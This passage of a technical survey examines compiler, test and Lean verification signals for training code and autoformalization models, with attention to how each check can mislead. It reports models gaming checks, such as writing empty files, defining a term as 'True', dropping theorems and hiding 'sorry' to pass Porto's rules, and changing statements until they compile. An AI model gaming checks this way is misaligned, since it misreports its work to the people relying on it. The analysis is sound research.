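| Parses | The text follows the grammar of the language | The text is not a program in this language | Milliseconds, and no inputs |
| Compiles or type-checks | Names have declarations and types fit together, given these tools and libraries | These tools cannot build it, perhaps only because a library is missing | Usually seconds, plus an environment with the right libraries |
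| Runs without crashing | It finished on these inputs | It crashed or ran out of time on one of them | Inputs, and a safe place to run untrusted code |
| Passes tests | It returned the expected outputs on these inputs | It returned a wrong output, if the expected outputs are right | Expected outputs as well, which someone has to supply |
| Proved equivalent | It matches the original on every input that the proof covers | Nothing, unless the tool found an input on which the programs differ | Seconds to weeks of work, and a formal model of both languages |

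In a compiled language, a program that passes a test has also parsed, compiled and run. In Python, type checking is optional, so a program can pass all its tests even though a type checker rejects it. Some checks also have to wait until enough of the program exists, since a half-written function can't be tested. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) describes a technique that runs compilers, type checkers and tests while a model is still writing a translation, and can send the model back to rewrite a part that fails. Each check has its own condition for when it applies.

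Running without crashing is weak evidence that a program is correct. In *More with Less* (2026), a paper on translating parallel scientific code, the automatic check accepts a translation if the compiled program exits with code zero (the usual signal for "no error") and does not print the word FAIL. An empty program would meet both conditions. Because such false positives inflate the measured success rate, the researchers had a language model look for defects afterwards.

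A fail from the strongest checks in the table carries little information. *Faultless* reports how an older proof technique did on pairs of programs that should be equivalent, because compiler and decompiler transformations had produced one from the other. The technique proved about 4% to 5% of the pairs equivalent, crashed on 14% to 17%, and could not prove the rest. Decompilers make mistakes, so a few pairs may have differed. A developer who marked every unproved translation as wrong would still have rejected nearly all the correct ones.

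### Rewards that follow the order

Staged rewards, such as the four-step scale in *CodeRL*, give partial credit for getting further down the list of checks. A policy can then learn even from a task on which all its attempts fail, as long as they fail at different stages. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to write fast programs in six languages with these scores:

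- −0.05 if the output contains no program that the software can extract;
- 0 if the program does not compile;
- +0.05 if it compiles but does not run successfully;
- +0.10 if it runs and returns a wrong output;
- at least +0.15 if it is correct, rising to 1.26 if it is also as fast as an expert's version.

The policy wrote eight programs for each task, and training compared each program's score with the average of the eight. If seven programs fail to compile and one compiles but crashes, the crashing one scores above average, so training makes the policy more likely to write it.

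Giving failed programs only small scores keeps training focused on correctness over partial progress when a group contains both. The small scores have less effect when every program in the group fails. In its standard form, the training method that Jing and colleagues used divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the gaps between scores. A program that compiles but crashes, in a group with seven that don't compile, is then reinforced exactly as strongly as a fast, correct program in a group with seven wrong ones.

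The steps measure how far a program gets, not how close its algorithm is to a correct one. So even under the fuller tests, Translation I of the array-minimum example scores +0.10 and Translation II scores 0, the same order as on the *CodeRL* scale.

On 306 tasks from families that the policy had not seen, the share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. It reached only 39.5% when the researchers gave all failed programs the same score. But a reward for correctness alone, which also treats all failures alike, reached 50.0%, so the lower figure is not clear evidence that the steps help. Each variant had a single training run, and Jing and colleagues state that the comparison cannot show that any one component is necessary.

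A reward can also use more detail than these stages provide. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes scoring every edit a coding agent makes, partly by the change in the number of compiler errors. In an illustrative record, removing three errors contributes 1.5 of a total reward of 1.924. Deleting a faulty function lowers the error count just as repairing it does, so such a reward also needs a check on the finished task. Zhang presents it as a supplement to a reward for the finished task.

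### How far the compiler is an oracle

Wu and colleagues call the compiler infallible on syntax, but they also describe its feedback as an "oracle-like signal". The second, more cautious description is more accurate, even if the only question is whether a program compiles.

A compiler's result holds only for the version, flags and libraries used. Zhang proves that repeated requests to a compiler or similar tool give identical results, but the proof assumes that the files, tool and configuration stay fixed and that the tool is deterministic. Suppose Translation II fails to compile because it lacks the line `#include <algorithm>`, which makes `min_element` available in C++. Some versions of the standard library also include that function through other headers, and Translation II would compile with one of those. Both translations would then pass, and the compiler would no longer produce a preference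 pair.

A policy can also learn to write for only one version of a compiler. In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compiled only with version 4.15 of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. They note that models trained to write for one version often do poorly on another. They also found compilation slow enough to be a bottleneck, so their software first rejects texts with missing imports or unmatched brackets, then combines many statements into one file for the compiler to process together.

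In Python, "compiles" means little more than "parses". The standard compiler turns source code into bytecode, a simpler form that the interpreter runs, without checking whether names exist or types match. A function containing `return mn(A)` instead of `return min(A)` compiles and fails only when someone calls it. A compilation label therefore carries less information for Python than for C++ or Java, where the compiler would catch the misspelling.

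Even whether a program compiles can be undecidable. A C++ template is a pattern from which the compiler generates code, and templates can refer to themselves. *Template Metaprogramming*, a reference page for C++ programmers, notes that templates can carry out any computation if nothing limits their recursion. We could therefore write templates that simulate a machine $M$ on an input $x$ and produce a type error if $M$ halts. The program would compile exactly when $M$ never halts, so a compiler that always accepted or rejected such programs correctly would solve the halting problem. Radu Grigore proved in 2017 that type checking in Java is also undecidable, because of how its generic types interact with inheritance.

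Real compilers limit how deeply templates can nest. The C++ standard recommends that they support at least 1,024 levels. By default, GCC stops at 900 levels and Clang at 1,024, so a program that needs 1,000 levels compiles with Clang but not with GCC.

A compiler that limits how deeply templates nest can still run for a very long time. *C++ templates are turing complete* (2005), a blog post, reproduces a short program by Todd Veldhuizen that took more than 24 hours to compile on a dual-processor machine. Its templates nest only 16 levels deep, but each level has five branches, so the compiler must generate $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion, types. A training pipeline therefore also needs a time limit, and whether a program near that limit passes depends on how busy the machine is.

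Compilers also have bugs. In a miscompilation, the compiler accepts a program but produces code that does something else, so a correct translation can fail its tests. Finding such bugs requires some way of knowing what the compiled program should do. *Soliduzz* (2026) tests compilers for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) by generating programs that compute the same value in two ways, such as $2 \times x$ and $x + x$. If the results differ after compilation, this indicates a bug. Other tools compile the same program with several compilers or settings and compare the results. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) also cites Alive2, which proves that individual code transformations in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, preserve what the code does.

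These problems probably affect few of the short programs that policies write in training, provided that developers keep the compiler version fixed and allow enough time for compilation. They are still a reason to record the version and settings with every label. Much larger errors arise when developers treat a successful compilation as evidence that the code means what was intended, and researchers have measured those errors best in Lean.

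### Lean statements that compile but mean something else

Users of the proof assistant Lean write a mathematical statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. To check a textbook theorem this way, someone must first translate it into Lean, which is called autoformalization when a model does it. Lean can find type errors in the translated statement, but it cannot check whether the statement matches the original theorem.

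*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives a simple example. For any two non-negative numbers, the square root of their product is at most their average. If a model writes a Lean version that requires both numbers to be at least 1, the statement compiles and Lean accepts a proof of it, but the theorem no longer covers a pair such as 1/2 and 1/3.

Such changes can be hard to spot. Guo and colleagues took 800 mathematical problems, each with a correct Lean statement, and had a model write four altered versions of each statement. They kept only alterations that compiled, changed the meaning, and had more than 95% character similarity to the original. Because the correct and altered statements all compiled, compilation could not separate them. Two language models used as judges accepted 8% and 10% of the altered statements. Requiring both models to approve a statement cut this to 6%, but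 the pair then accepted only 60% of the correct statements.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when models translate without anyone trying to mislead them. They tested eight systems on 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. They counted an output as faithful if it compiled and the language models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original meaning. Because a theorem can have several correct Lean versions, they did not compare outputs with a reference answer.

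On 59 outputs from a separate system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times (91.5%). Its errors were mostly false negatives. Reviewers confirmed about 96% of its acceptances but only 77% to 81% of its rejections.

For all eight systems, more outputs compiled than passed as faithful, with gaps from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The table shows three of these systems and two newer models that the researchers tested separately with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. The last column gives the part of the gap that reviewers attributed to real translation errors after a closer look. The reviewers were people for the agent and other language models for the rest.

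| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Gap (points) | Real errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 12.8 | 1.3 |

A system whose outputs rarely compile cannot have a large gap, so a small gap does not by itself show that a system is reliable. Goedel-Prover, a model trained to write proofs, had a gap of 14.5 points, about half the agent's. But judges accepted at most 6.2% of its outputs, so more than two thirds of the outputs that compiled failed the test of meaning.

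The agent could search Lean's mathematical library, request drafts from a specialized model, and read the compiler's error messages before trying again. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of its 198 compiling outputs (27%) were wrong. A developer who labelled this agent's outputs as good because they compiled would have mislabelled at least a quarter of them.

In one of these errors, the original statement is that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The agent's version compiled even though it is false, because the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies its conditions but does not contain the identity.

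Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with all eight combinations of its three tools to find out which one caused the gap. Compiler feedback raised the compilation rate by 49.3 percentage points on average. Outputs that also passed as faithful accounted for 27.2 of those points, and the other 22.1 came from outputs that compiled but did not pass as faithful. Compiler feedback was still the most useful of the three tools for producing faithful statements, but an agent that keeps changing a statement until it compiles can also change its meaning. With compiler feedback, 83% of statements passed as faithful when the agent finished in one or two steps, compared with 11.5% when it needed 19 to 24. Harder theorems probably need more steps, so the repairs themselves may account for only part of this drop.

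The two newer models make far fewer translation errors. The judge rejected 54 of their compiling outputs, but the review attributed only 4 of these to translation errors. Most of the other rejections came from errors by the judge or defects in the textbook statements. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's version of a theorem and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two versions equivalent.

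When a system makes few errors, most of the judge's rejections can be mistakes. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful outputs and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's compiling outputs are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of its rejections are correct. The review of the newer models has weaknesses, since Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own outputs and nobody reviewed the outputs that the judge accepted. Even so, the older agent's large gap is a poor guide to how today's best models translate statements of this kind.

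### Five rules that a compiling file can satisfy

A developer might hope to close the gap by adding rules about what a file must contain. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried this while building a system that translates mathematical papers into Lean and checks whether their theorems are new. The models received compiler errors and tried again, but Porto did not train them on the verdicts. Five failures appeared one after another:

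1. In the first run, all five files were empty. An empty file contains no errors, so it compiles. Porto then required every file to contain at least one substantive declaration.
2. A model satisfied this rule by defining "congruent number", a technical term in number theory, simply as `True`. Porto rewrote the prompt to discourage trivial definitions.
3. For the same paper, the model then wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem.
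4. Another file contained `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing part, inside a supporting definition, where the check did not find it.
5. A theorem of the form "A if and only if B" became "if A then B" or its converse. The definitions were right and the half that remained was correct.

If developers had trained a policy to maximize compilation, it could have earned the maximum reward with an empty file, which compiles and is much easier to write than a theorem.

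Porto later compared seven translations that compiled with the original papers and found four faithful and three not. Seven is too few to estimate a rate, and the four faithful ones came from papers that Porto had already used to choose the model. Porto concludes that human auditing is unavoidable, because no rule about the text of a file can establish what it means. The claim about rules is well supported, but the conclusion that humans must do the auditing goes further than the evidence. The two judges used by Zhang and colleagues agreed with the human majority in more than 90% of cases, while pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other in 76% to 91%. Human review is also imperfect, though researchers measure the other checks against it.

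Larger projects show the same failures. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Meta announced in spring 2026 that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta had relied mainly on other models to check the meaning. Lean users soon began to examine the results, and one of them checked a book for which Meta reported 56% of the statements done and could not find a single one without a fatal error.

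Mickus and Petkevičius propose giving each theorem two grades from 0 to 4. The first records how completely Lean has checked the proof. The second can be as high as the first only if an audit finds that the theorem's statement matches its source. They applied the scheme to ten projects in a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying large integers. The campaign's website marked five projects as proved, but only three of these established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers. In a separate session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none advanced the open problem it was working on.

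### A theorem about a number that does not exist

Lean's library gives many functions a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined, as with the inverse of a non-invertible matrix. Bastounis and colleagues use this to show how a faulty statement can pass unnoticed.

Imagine a textbook that lists polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \ldots$ with integer coefficients in the variables $n, x_1, \ldots, x_k$. For a particular polynomial $p_e$, some natural numbers $n$ may leave the equation $p_e(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = 0$ without any solution in natural numbers, and the author calls the smallest of them $n_e$. The author then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that

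$$(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1.$$

This is true of every number, if $r_e$ is a number. But the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$ has a solution for every $n$, namely $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ does not exist and the remark doesn't refer to anything.

A natural Lean translation finds $n_e$ with the function `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. In Lean, $n_e$ is therefore 0 and $r_e$ is 1, so the theorem reduces to $4 = 4$ and Lean accepts it. A model that retries until Lean accepts its translation would stop here and report success.

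Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always detect this problem. The proof uses a theorem of Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich, which lets us turn any program $M$ into a polynomial that has a solution for each $n$ exactly when $M$ halts on input $n$. For this polynomial, $n_e$ is the smallest input on which $M$ runs forever, so $n_e$ exists unless $M$ halts on every input. Deciding whether a program halts on every input is exactly as hard as deciding whether two programs that may run forever are equivalent, so even a solution to the halting problem would not be enough to decide it.

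The researchers make the question harder, without any upper limit, by making the definition of $n_e$ more elaborate, and conclude that faithful autoformalization "is harder than any computational problem". This is true of a translator that must handle every possible text and decline whenever a term is undefined. As with Rice's theorem for programs, we cannot infer from it how often a translator will go wrong on ordinary textbooks. In cases like this one, the translator can write "if $n_e$ exists" into the Lean statement as an explicit assumption. This would not meet the researchers' definition of faithfulness, because the translator would not have found out whether the original makes sense, but a reader could at least see what the theorem depends on.

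### A checked theorem beside an unchecked argument

Even when a Lean statement is faithful, its proof may differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, and a faulty proof that factorized the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factors. The Lean file compiled, but nothing in it showed that the original argument was wrong.

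The same can happen in research mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. It published a paper and Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and reported two differences.

The first is a lemma that bounds the derivatives of one function in terms of the derivatives of another. Controlling $m$ derivatives of the output requires $m + 4$ derivatives of the input in the paper but $m + 5$ in Lean, so the Lean result is weaker. The two results differ because their proofs sum different infinite series.

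The second is a bound on the effect of pressure, used to prove that two solutions must be identical. The paper's bound uses one quantity, which measures the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version also uses a quantity that measures how quickly this difference varies in space, and it is proved differently. Neither bound directly implies the other, but the Lean version is stronger in one respect because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

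Neither difference weakens the final theorem, because the kernel checked the whole Lean proof, including the versions of these lemmas that it uses. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not argue that the paper contains a mistake. They object to treating the Lean code as a check on the paper's reasoning. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma with $m + 4$ derivatives in other work cannot cite the Lean code in support and must check the paper's argument.

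## Building preference pairs from compilation results

Whether a program compiles shows little about what it means, but developers can check this for every output without writing tests. Wu and colleagues based CTO, a training method for code translation, on this check. Compilation results alone determine which of two translations is preferred, and a learned score of meaning then adjusts the pair's weight in training.

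### From parallel code to pairs

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on parallel code, meaning programs that do the same job in two languages. Wu and colleagues used about 20,600 program pairs in C++, Java and Python from a dataset called XLCoST.
2. Sample 10 translations of each source program from the fine-tuned model. They used a temperature of 0.9. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and a low value would give ten nearly identical translations.)
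3. Compile every candidate with one fixed version of the compiler and libraries.
4. Split the candidates into those that compile and those that fail. A source program whose candidates all fall on one side gives no pair.
5. Find the compiling and the failing candidate that are most alike, using `git-diff`, a tool that lists the differences between two files. The compiling one becomes the chosen output and the failing one the rejected output.
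6. Train on the pairs, with the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model.

Compiling takes relatively little compute. If both directions of every program pair serve as prompts, there are about 41,000 prompts and 410,000 candidates. At one second per candidate, a machine with 64 processor cores would compile them all in under two hours.

The paper does not report compiler versions, the share of candidates that compiled or the number of pairs that resulted. It also doesn't explain what counts as compiling in Python, where the standard compiler checks little beyond syntax. A team repeating the work would have to settle these points itself. The share of candidates that compiled matters most, because it determines how much training signal the compiler can provide.

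### When the label is sound

A program that does not compile cannot run, so the rejected output in a compiler-labelled pair is always faulty as delivered. The compiler therefore cannot produce an inverted label, which would reject a correct program in favour of a faulty one. Labels from a test suite with a wrong expected output, or from a language model acting as judge, can be inverted.

The guarantee holds only if every program that would compile for users also compiles on the training machine. If that machine lacks a library that users have, for example, a label could again be inverted.

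Even in the right environment, the chosen output may be wrong, and how often depends on how good the model already is. After fine-tuning, CodeLlama-7B passed all the tests on 79.6% of tasks in TransCoder-Test, a translation benchmark, averaged over six directions between the three languages. Only programs that compile can pass, so at least 79.6% of its compiling translations passed. CodeT5, a much smaller model, passed 28.7% when translating from Python to Java on the HumanEval-X benchmark. If 80% of those translations compiled, nearly two thirds of the compiling ones were wrong.

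A wrong chosen output does the most harm when the rejected one is nearly right. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a plausible wrong program. A model had to reconstruct a function that fills an array by starting from a given number and adding two at each step. Its version compiled, but for the input 3 it returned 3, 7, 9 instead of 3, 5, 7, because it used the formula `(i + 1) * 2 + size` where `i * 2 + size` was correct. If another candidate had the correct formula but lacked a semicolon, the compiler's label would rank the wrong formula above the right one, as it does with the array-minimum pair.

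*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 52,669 programs written by seven models that failed to compile. All seven models made many basic mistakes, such as missing imports, undeclared variables and simple type mismatches. A programmer can often fix a missing import by adding one line, so a failed compilation is weak evidence that the algorithm is bad.

### The case for close matches

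Choosing similar candidates limits this damage. Suppose two programs share an opening $c$ and then continue differently, the chosen one with $u$ and the rejected one with $v$. The probability of a program is the probability of its opening times that of its continuation, so

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi(u \mid x, c) - \log \pi(v \mid x, c).$$

When two candidates share an opening, its terms cancel in the DPO loss, so the loss does not train the policy on it. A pair that uses the same algorithm and differs only in a semicolon near the end therefore trains the policy on the semicolon. If the candidates use different algorithms, the pair also trains the policy to prefer one algorithm, although compiling does not show which algorithm is right.

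Rust, a language with unusually strict compile-time rules, provides a good example of an informative close pair. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) shows a function that takes a reference to the first part of a message, deletes that part from the message, and then tries to read the reference. The compiler rejects it. The repaired version copies the first part before the deletion. The two programs differ in only one expression, and that difference is the whole reason the compiler rejects one and accepts the other.

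D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested the general idea on chat replies. When two outputs differ in many ways, the training signal does not show which difference mattered. They had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used each revision as the chosen output. For comparison, they had GPT-4 Turbo write replies from scratch. Training on the revisions gave the best results of the four datasets they tried, which they credited mainly to the closeness of the pairs.

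On average, a revision and its original shared 43% of their combined token vocabulary, compared with 24% for replies written from scratch, but two C++ files that differ by one import line may share nearly all of it. The experiment supports moving from loosely related pairs to more closely related ones, but it did not test pairs that are almost identical.

*Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning With Preference Optimization For Visual Program Generation* (2025) makes faulty versions of a correct program by editing its graph, then uses the version with the smallest edit distance as the rejected output.

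### The case against close matches

DPO only has to widen the gap between the two outputs, and it can do so while both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the probability of chosen outputs "likelihood displacement" and shows that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

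This happens because a model picks a word by comparing a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, with a similar list for every word in its vocabulary. Training on this pair moves the hidden state along the difference between the lists for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one list from the other removes what the two words have in common, including most of their negative meaning, and the result can point towards an unrelated or even opposite word.

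For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of risk from the hidden states. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states across all positions in the chosen output, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Their score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

where the first term is large when the two sums point the same way. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of harmful requests to other responses, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the chosen output.

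Several later papers also attribute this to similar pairs. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), DPO often lowers the probability of both outputs when they have similar meanings, so the model favours outputs that are neither chosen nor rejected. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the rejected output can dominate the loss, because the logarithm of a probability changes faster as the probability approaches zero. This matters more for code than for conversation. A chat model that moves away from one good reply may find another, but only a few responses to a mathematics or reasoning problem are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out.

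The pairs `git-diff` selects are not necessarily the harmful ones. `git-diff` compares only text, and Razin and colleagues found that measures based on shared tokens failed to identify harmful pairs. Their own score for a pair is zero when the two outputs' hidden states have identical sums, and it can be higher when the rejected output is longer than the chosen one. Two nearly identical programs of equal length might therefore carry less risk than two long chat replies.

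Developers can also keep the close pairs and change the loss:

- *DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected output's reward by a number between 0 and 1, so that pushing it down counts for less.
- *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) ignores the tokens of the rejected program that also appear in the corrected one. Training then lowers only the tokens involved in the error.
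- *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) restricts the preference loss to differing tokens in both programs. On its own, this led the model to write code that could not be parsed, which security scanners can mistake for secure code. The researchers added ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining tokens of the chosen program to prevent it.

Wu and colleagues did not compare closest matches with random ones, so their results show that training on close pairs can work, but not that closeness helped. They also did not report how the probability of chosen programs changed. A developer can check for displacement with little extra work by recording the average log-probability of the chosen programs during training. If it falls steadily while test results stop improving, close matching is a likely cause.

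Which compiling candidate is chosen may matter more than how close it is to the failing one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, while the choice of rejected response is often less important. CTO takes whichever compiling candidate is closest to a failure, even if another is more likely to be correct. An easy variation to test would be to pick the compiling candidate that scores best on meaning, then pair it with its closest failure.

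### How many prompts yield a pair

Suppose each of the ten candidates for a prompt compiles with probability $p$, independently of the others. All ten compile with probability $p^{10}$ and all ten fail with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. The prompt gives a usable pair in the remaining cases, so the yield is

$$1 - p^{10} - (1-p)^{10}.$$

| Compile rate | Prompts with a usable pair, 10 candidates | Same, 100 candidates | Outputs that fail to compile |
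|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 95% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 5% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a compile rate of 10% gives the same yield as one of 90%. Wu and colleagues found pairs harder to collect when the source was Python, because fewer of CodeT5's translations compiled.

If programs vary in difficulty, the yield is lower than the average compile rate suggests. Take an average of 90%. If every program has a 90% compile rate, 65% of prompts give a pair. If nine programs in ten always compile and the tenth never does, none of them gives a pair. (The yield curve bends downwards everywhere, so spreading out the compile rates around a fixed average can only reduce it.)

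A low yield of pairs can still be enough for training. With 41,000 prompts, a 99% compile rate gives up to about 3,900 pairs, many more than the few hundred problems Gee and colleagues used. Developers can also sample more candidates, though at a 99% compile rate it takes about 105 per prompt to match the yield of 10 at 90%. They can also use a loss that doesn't need pairs. Nechnech and colleagues keep problems whose candidates all pass or all fail for use with KTO, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad.

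The last column of the table shows a limit that extra sampling cannot remove. If 99% of a model's programs already compile, eliminating every compilation error could make at most one more program in a hundred correct. Any further gain would have to be indirect, for example if training on types also reduced the model's logic errors. Compiler labels therefore become scarcer and less useful as models improve.

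Preference pairs built from compilation results can still be useful in languages with strict compilers. Nogueira and colleagues gave the same problems to the same seven models in four languages and counted 23,416 compilation failures in Rust, 12,304 in C, 9,953 in C++ and 6,996 in Java. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's counts would be lower, but the order probably reflects how much each compiler checks and how much training code exists for each language. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) likewise found that smaller open models had particular trouble with Rust.

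Frontier models also have room to improve on two harder tasks. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven frontier and open-weight models on translating C repositories into Rust and writing Rust code for libraries whose interfaces had recently changed. In the second task, what a model learned from older code can be out of date, so the compiler can supply information the model lacks. Compiler messages sent while the models were still writing reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by more than messages sent after the models had finished.

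A model can also use a compiler as it works, instead of being trained on compiler verdicts. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), access to a compiler raised compile rates by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Models with a compiler had five attempts and those without had only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The models with a compiler repaired simple errors such as undeclared names but had difficulty when a program contained several errors at once. Their programs did not become more similar to the reference solutions, which again suggests that fixing compilation errors and getting the meaning right are largely separate tasks. For simple errors, using a compiler this way may make training unnecessary, but it requires extra attempts each time someone uses the model.

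### Scoring meaning with an encoder

CTO adds information about meaning through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Wu and colleagues started from Qwen3-Embedding, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained it to give a source program and a correct translation embeddings that point in nearly the same direction.

The encoder needs wrong translations to learn from. Wu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite each reference translation with a subtle change that altered its behaviour. Many of the rewritten programs remained valid code, so the encoder could not distinguish them by looking for syntax errors. Logic errors were the largest category. The encoder then trained on the contrastive loss

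$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(x,\,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i} e^{\cos(x,\,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings (1 if they point the same way), $x$ is the source program, $y^+$ the reference translation, $y_i^-$ the altered versions, and $\tau$ a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. The loss falls as the reference moves closer to the source program and the altered versions move away.

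An encoder can score a program that does not compile, which a test suite cannot do. In principle, the encoder can recognize that a translation with a missing semicolon has the right algorithm. However, the paper describes no check that each rewritten program behaves differently from the original. It includes a plot of the embeddings and reports the effect on the final translation model, but gives no error rate for the encoder on translations known to be correct or incorrect.

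To turn similarities into rewards, Wu and colleagues first convert each candidate's cosine $c$ into $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which stretches differences near 1. They then subtract the average over all candidates for the same source program and divide by the standard deviation. The resulting score measures how a candidate compares with the other candidates, not how good the group is. If five candidates have a cosine of 0.95 and five have 0.94, the scores are +1 and −1, and they would be the same if the second five had a cosine of 0.30. Even when all ten candidates are correct, some receive negative scores, and small, meaningless differences between embeddings can produce large differences in score.

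### How the score enters the loss

The derivation starts with two rewards for each output: $r_g$ for compiling and $r_s$ for meaning. CTO combines them as

$$r = w\,r_g + (1-w)\,r_s,$$

with $w = 0.5$ in the experiments. By the identity behind DPO, the difference between the two outputs' rewards under the ideal policy is $\beta$ times the difference between their values of $\log \rho$. Write $\Delta$ for $\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$, and $d_g$ and $d_s$ for the differences in the two rewards. Then

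$$w\,d_g + (1-w)\,d_s = \beta\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_g = \frac{\beta}{w}\Delta - \frac{1-w}{w}d_s.$$

Now assume that the label depends on the compilation reward alone, so that the probability of seeing $y_w$ chosen is $\sigma(d_g)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w}\Delta - \frac{1-w}{w}d_s\Big).$$

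This matches the paper's final loss, equation 7, but that loss does not follow from equation 6 as printed, which makes the label depend on the combined reward $r$. The difference in $r$ within a pair is $\beta\Delta$, so substituting it gives the ordinary DPO loss, without the score of meaning. The correct step appears in Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* derives the same form of loss for balancing goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and states that each set of labels follows one objective's reward. The slip does not affect the loss that CTO uses, and the assumption that corrects it fits the data because the compiler set the labels.

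The term with $d_s$ acts as a margin. If the encoder also prefers the chosen output, $d_s$ is positive and the policy must separate the two outputs further before the loss becomes small. If the encoder prefers the rejected output, a smaller separation is enough. The gradient with respect to $\Delta$ is

$$-\frac{\beta}{w}\,\sigma\Big(\frac{1-w}{w}d_s - \frac{\beta}{w}\Delta\Big).$$

Since $\sigma$ is always positive, training always pushes $\Delta$ up. The encoder can change only the strength of this push.

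For illustration, take $w = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 2$, which means that training has already raised the chosen output about 7.4 times as much as the rejected one. The weight, the value of $\sigma$ in the gradient, is then:

- 0.75 if the encoder favours the chosen output by 1.5;
- 0.40 if it has no preference;
- 0.13 if it favours the rejected output by 1.5.

If the encoder recognizes the better algorithm, a pair like the array-minimum example falls into the last group. It still trains the policy towards the wrong program, but less than a fifth as strongly as a pair on which the compiler and encoder agree.

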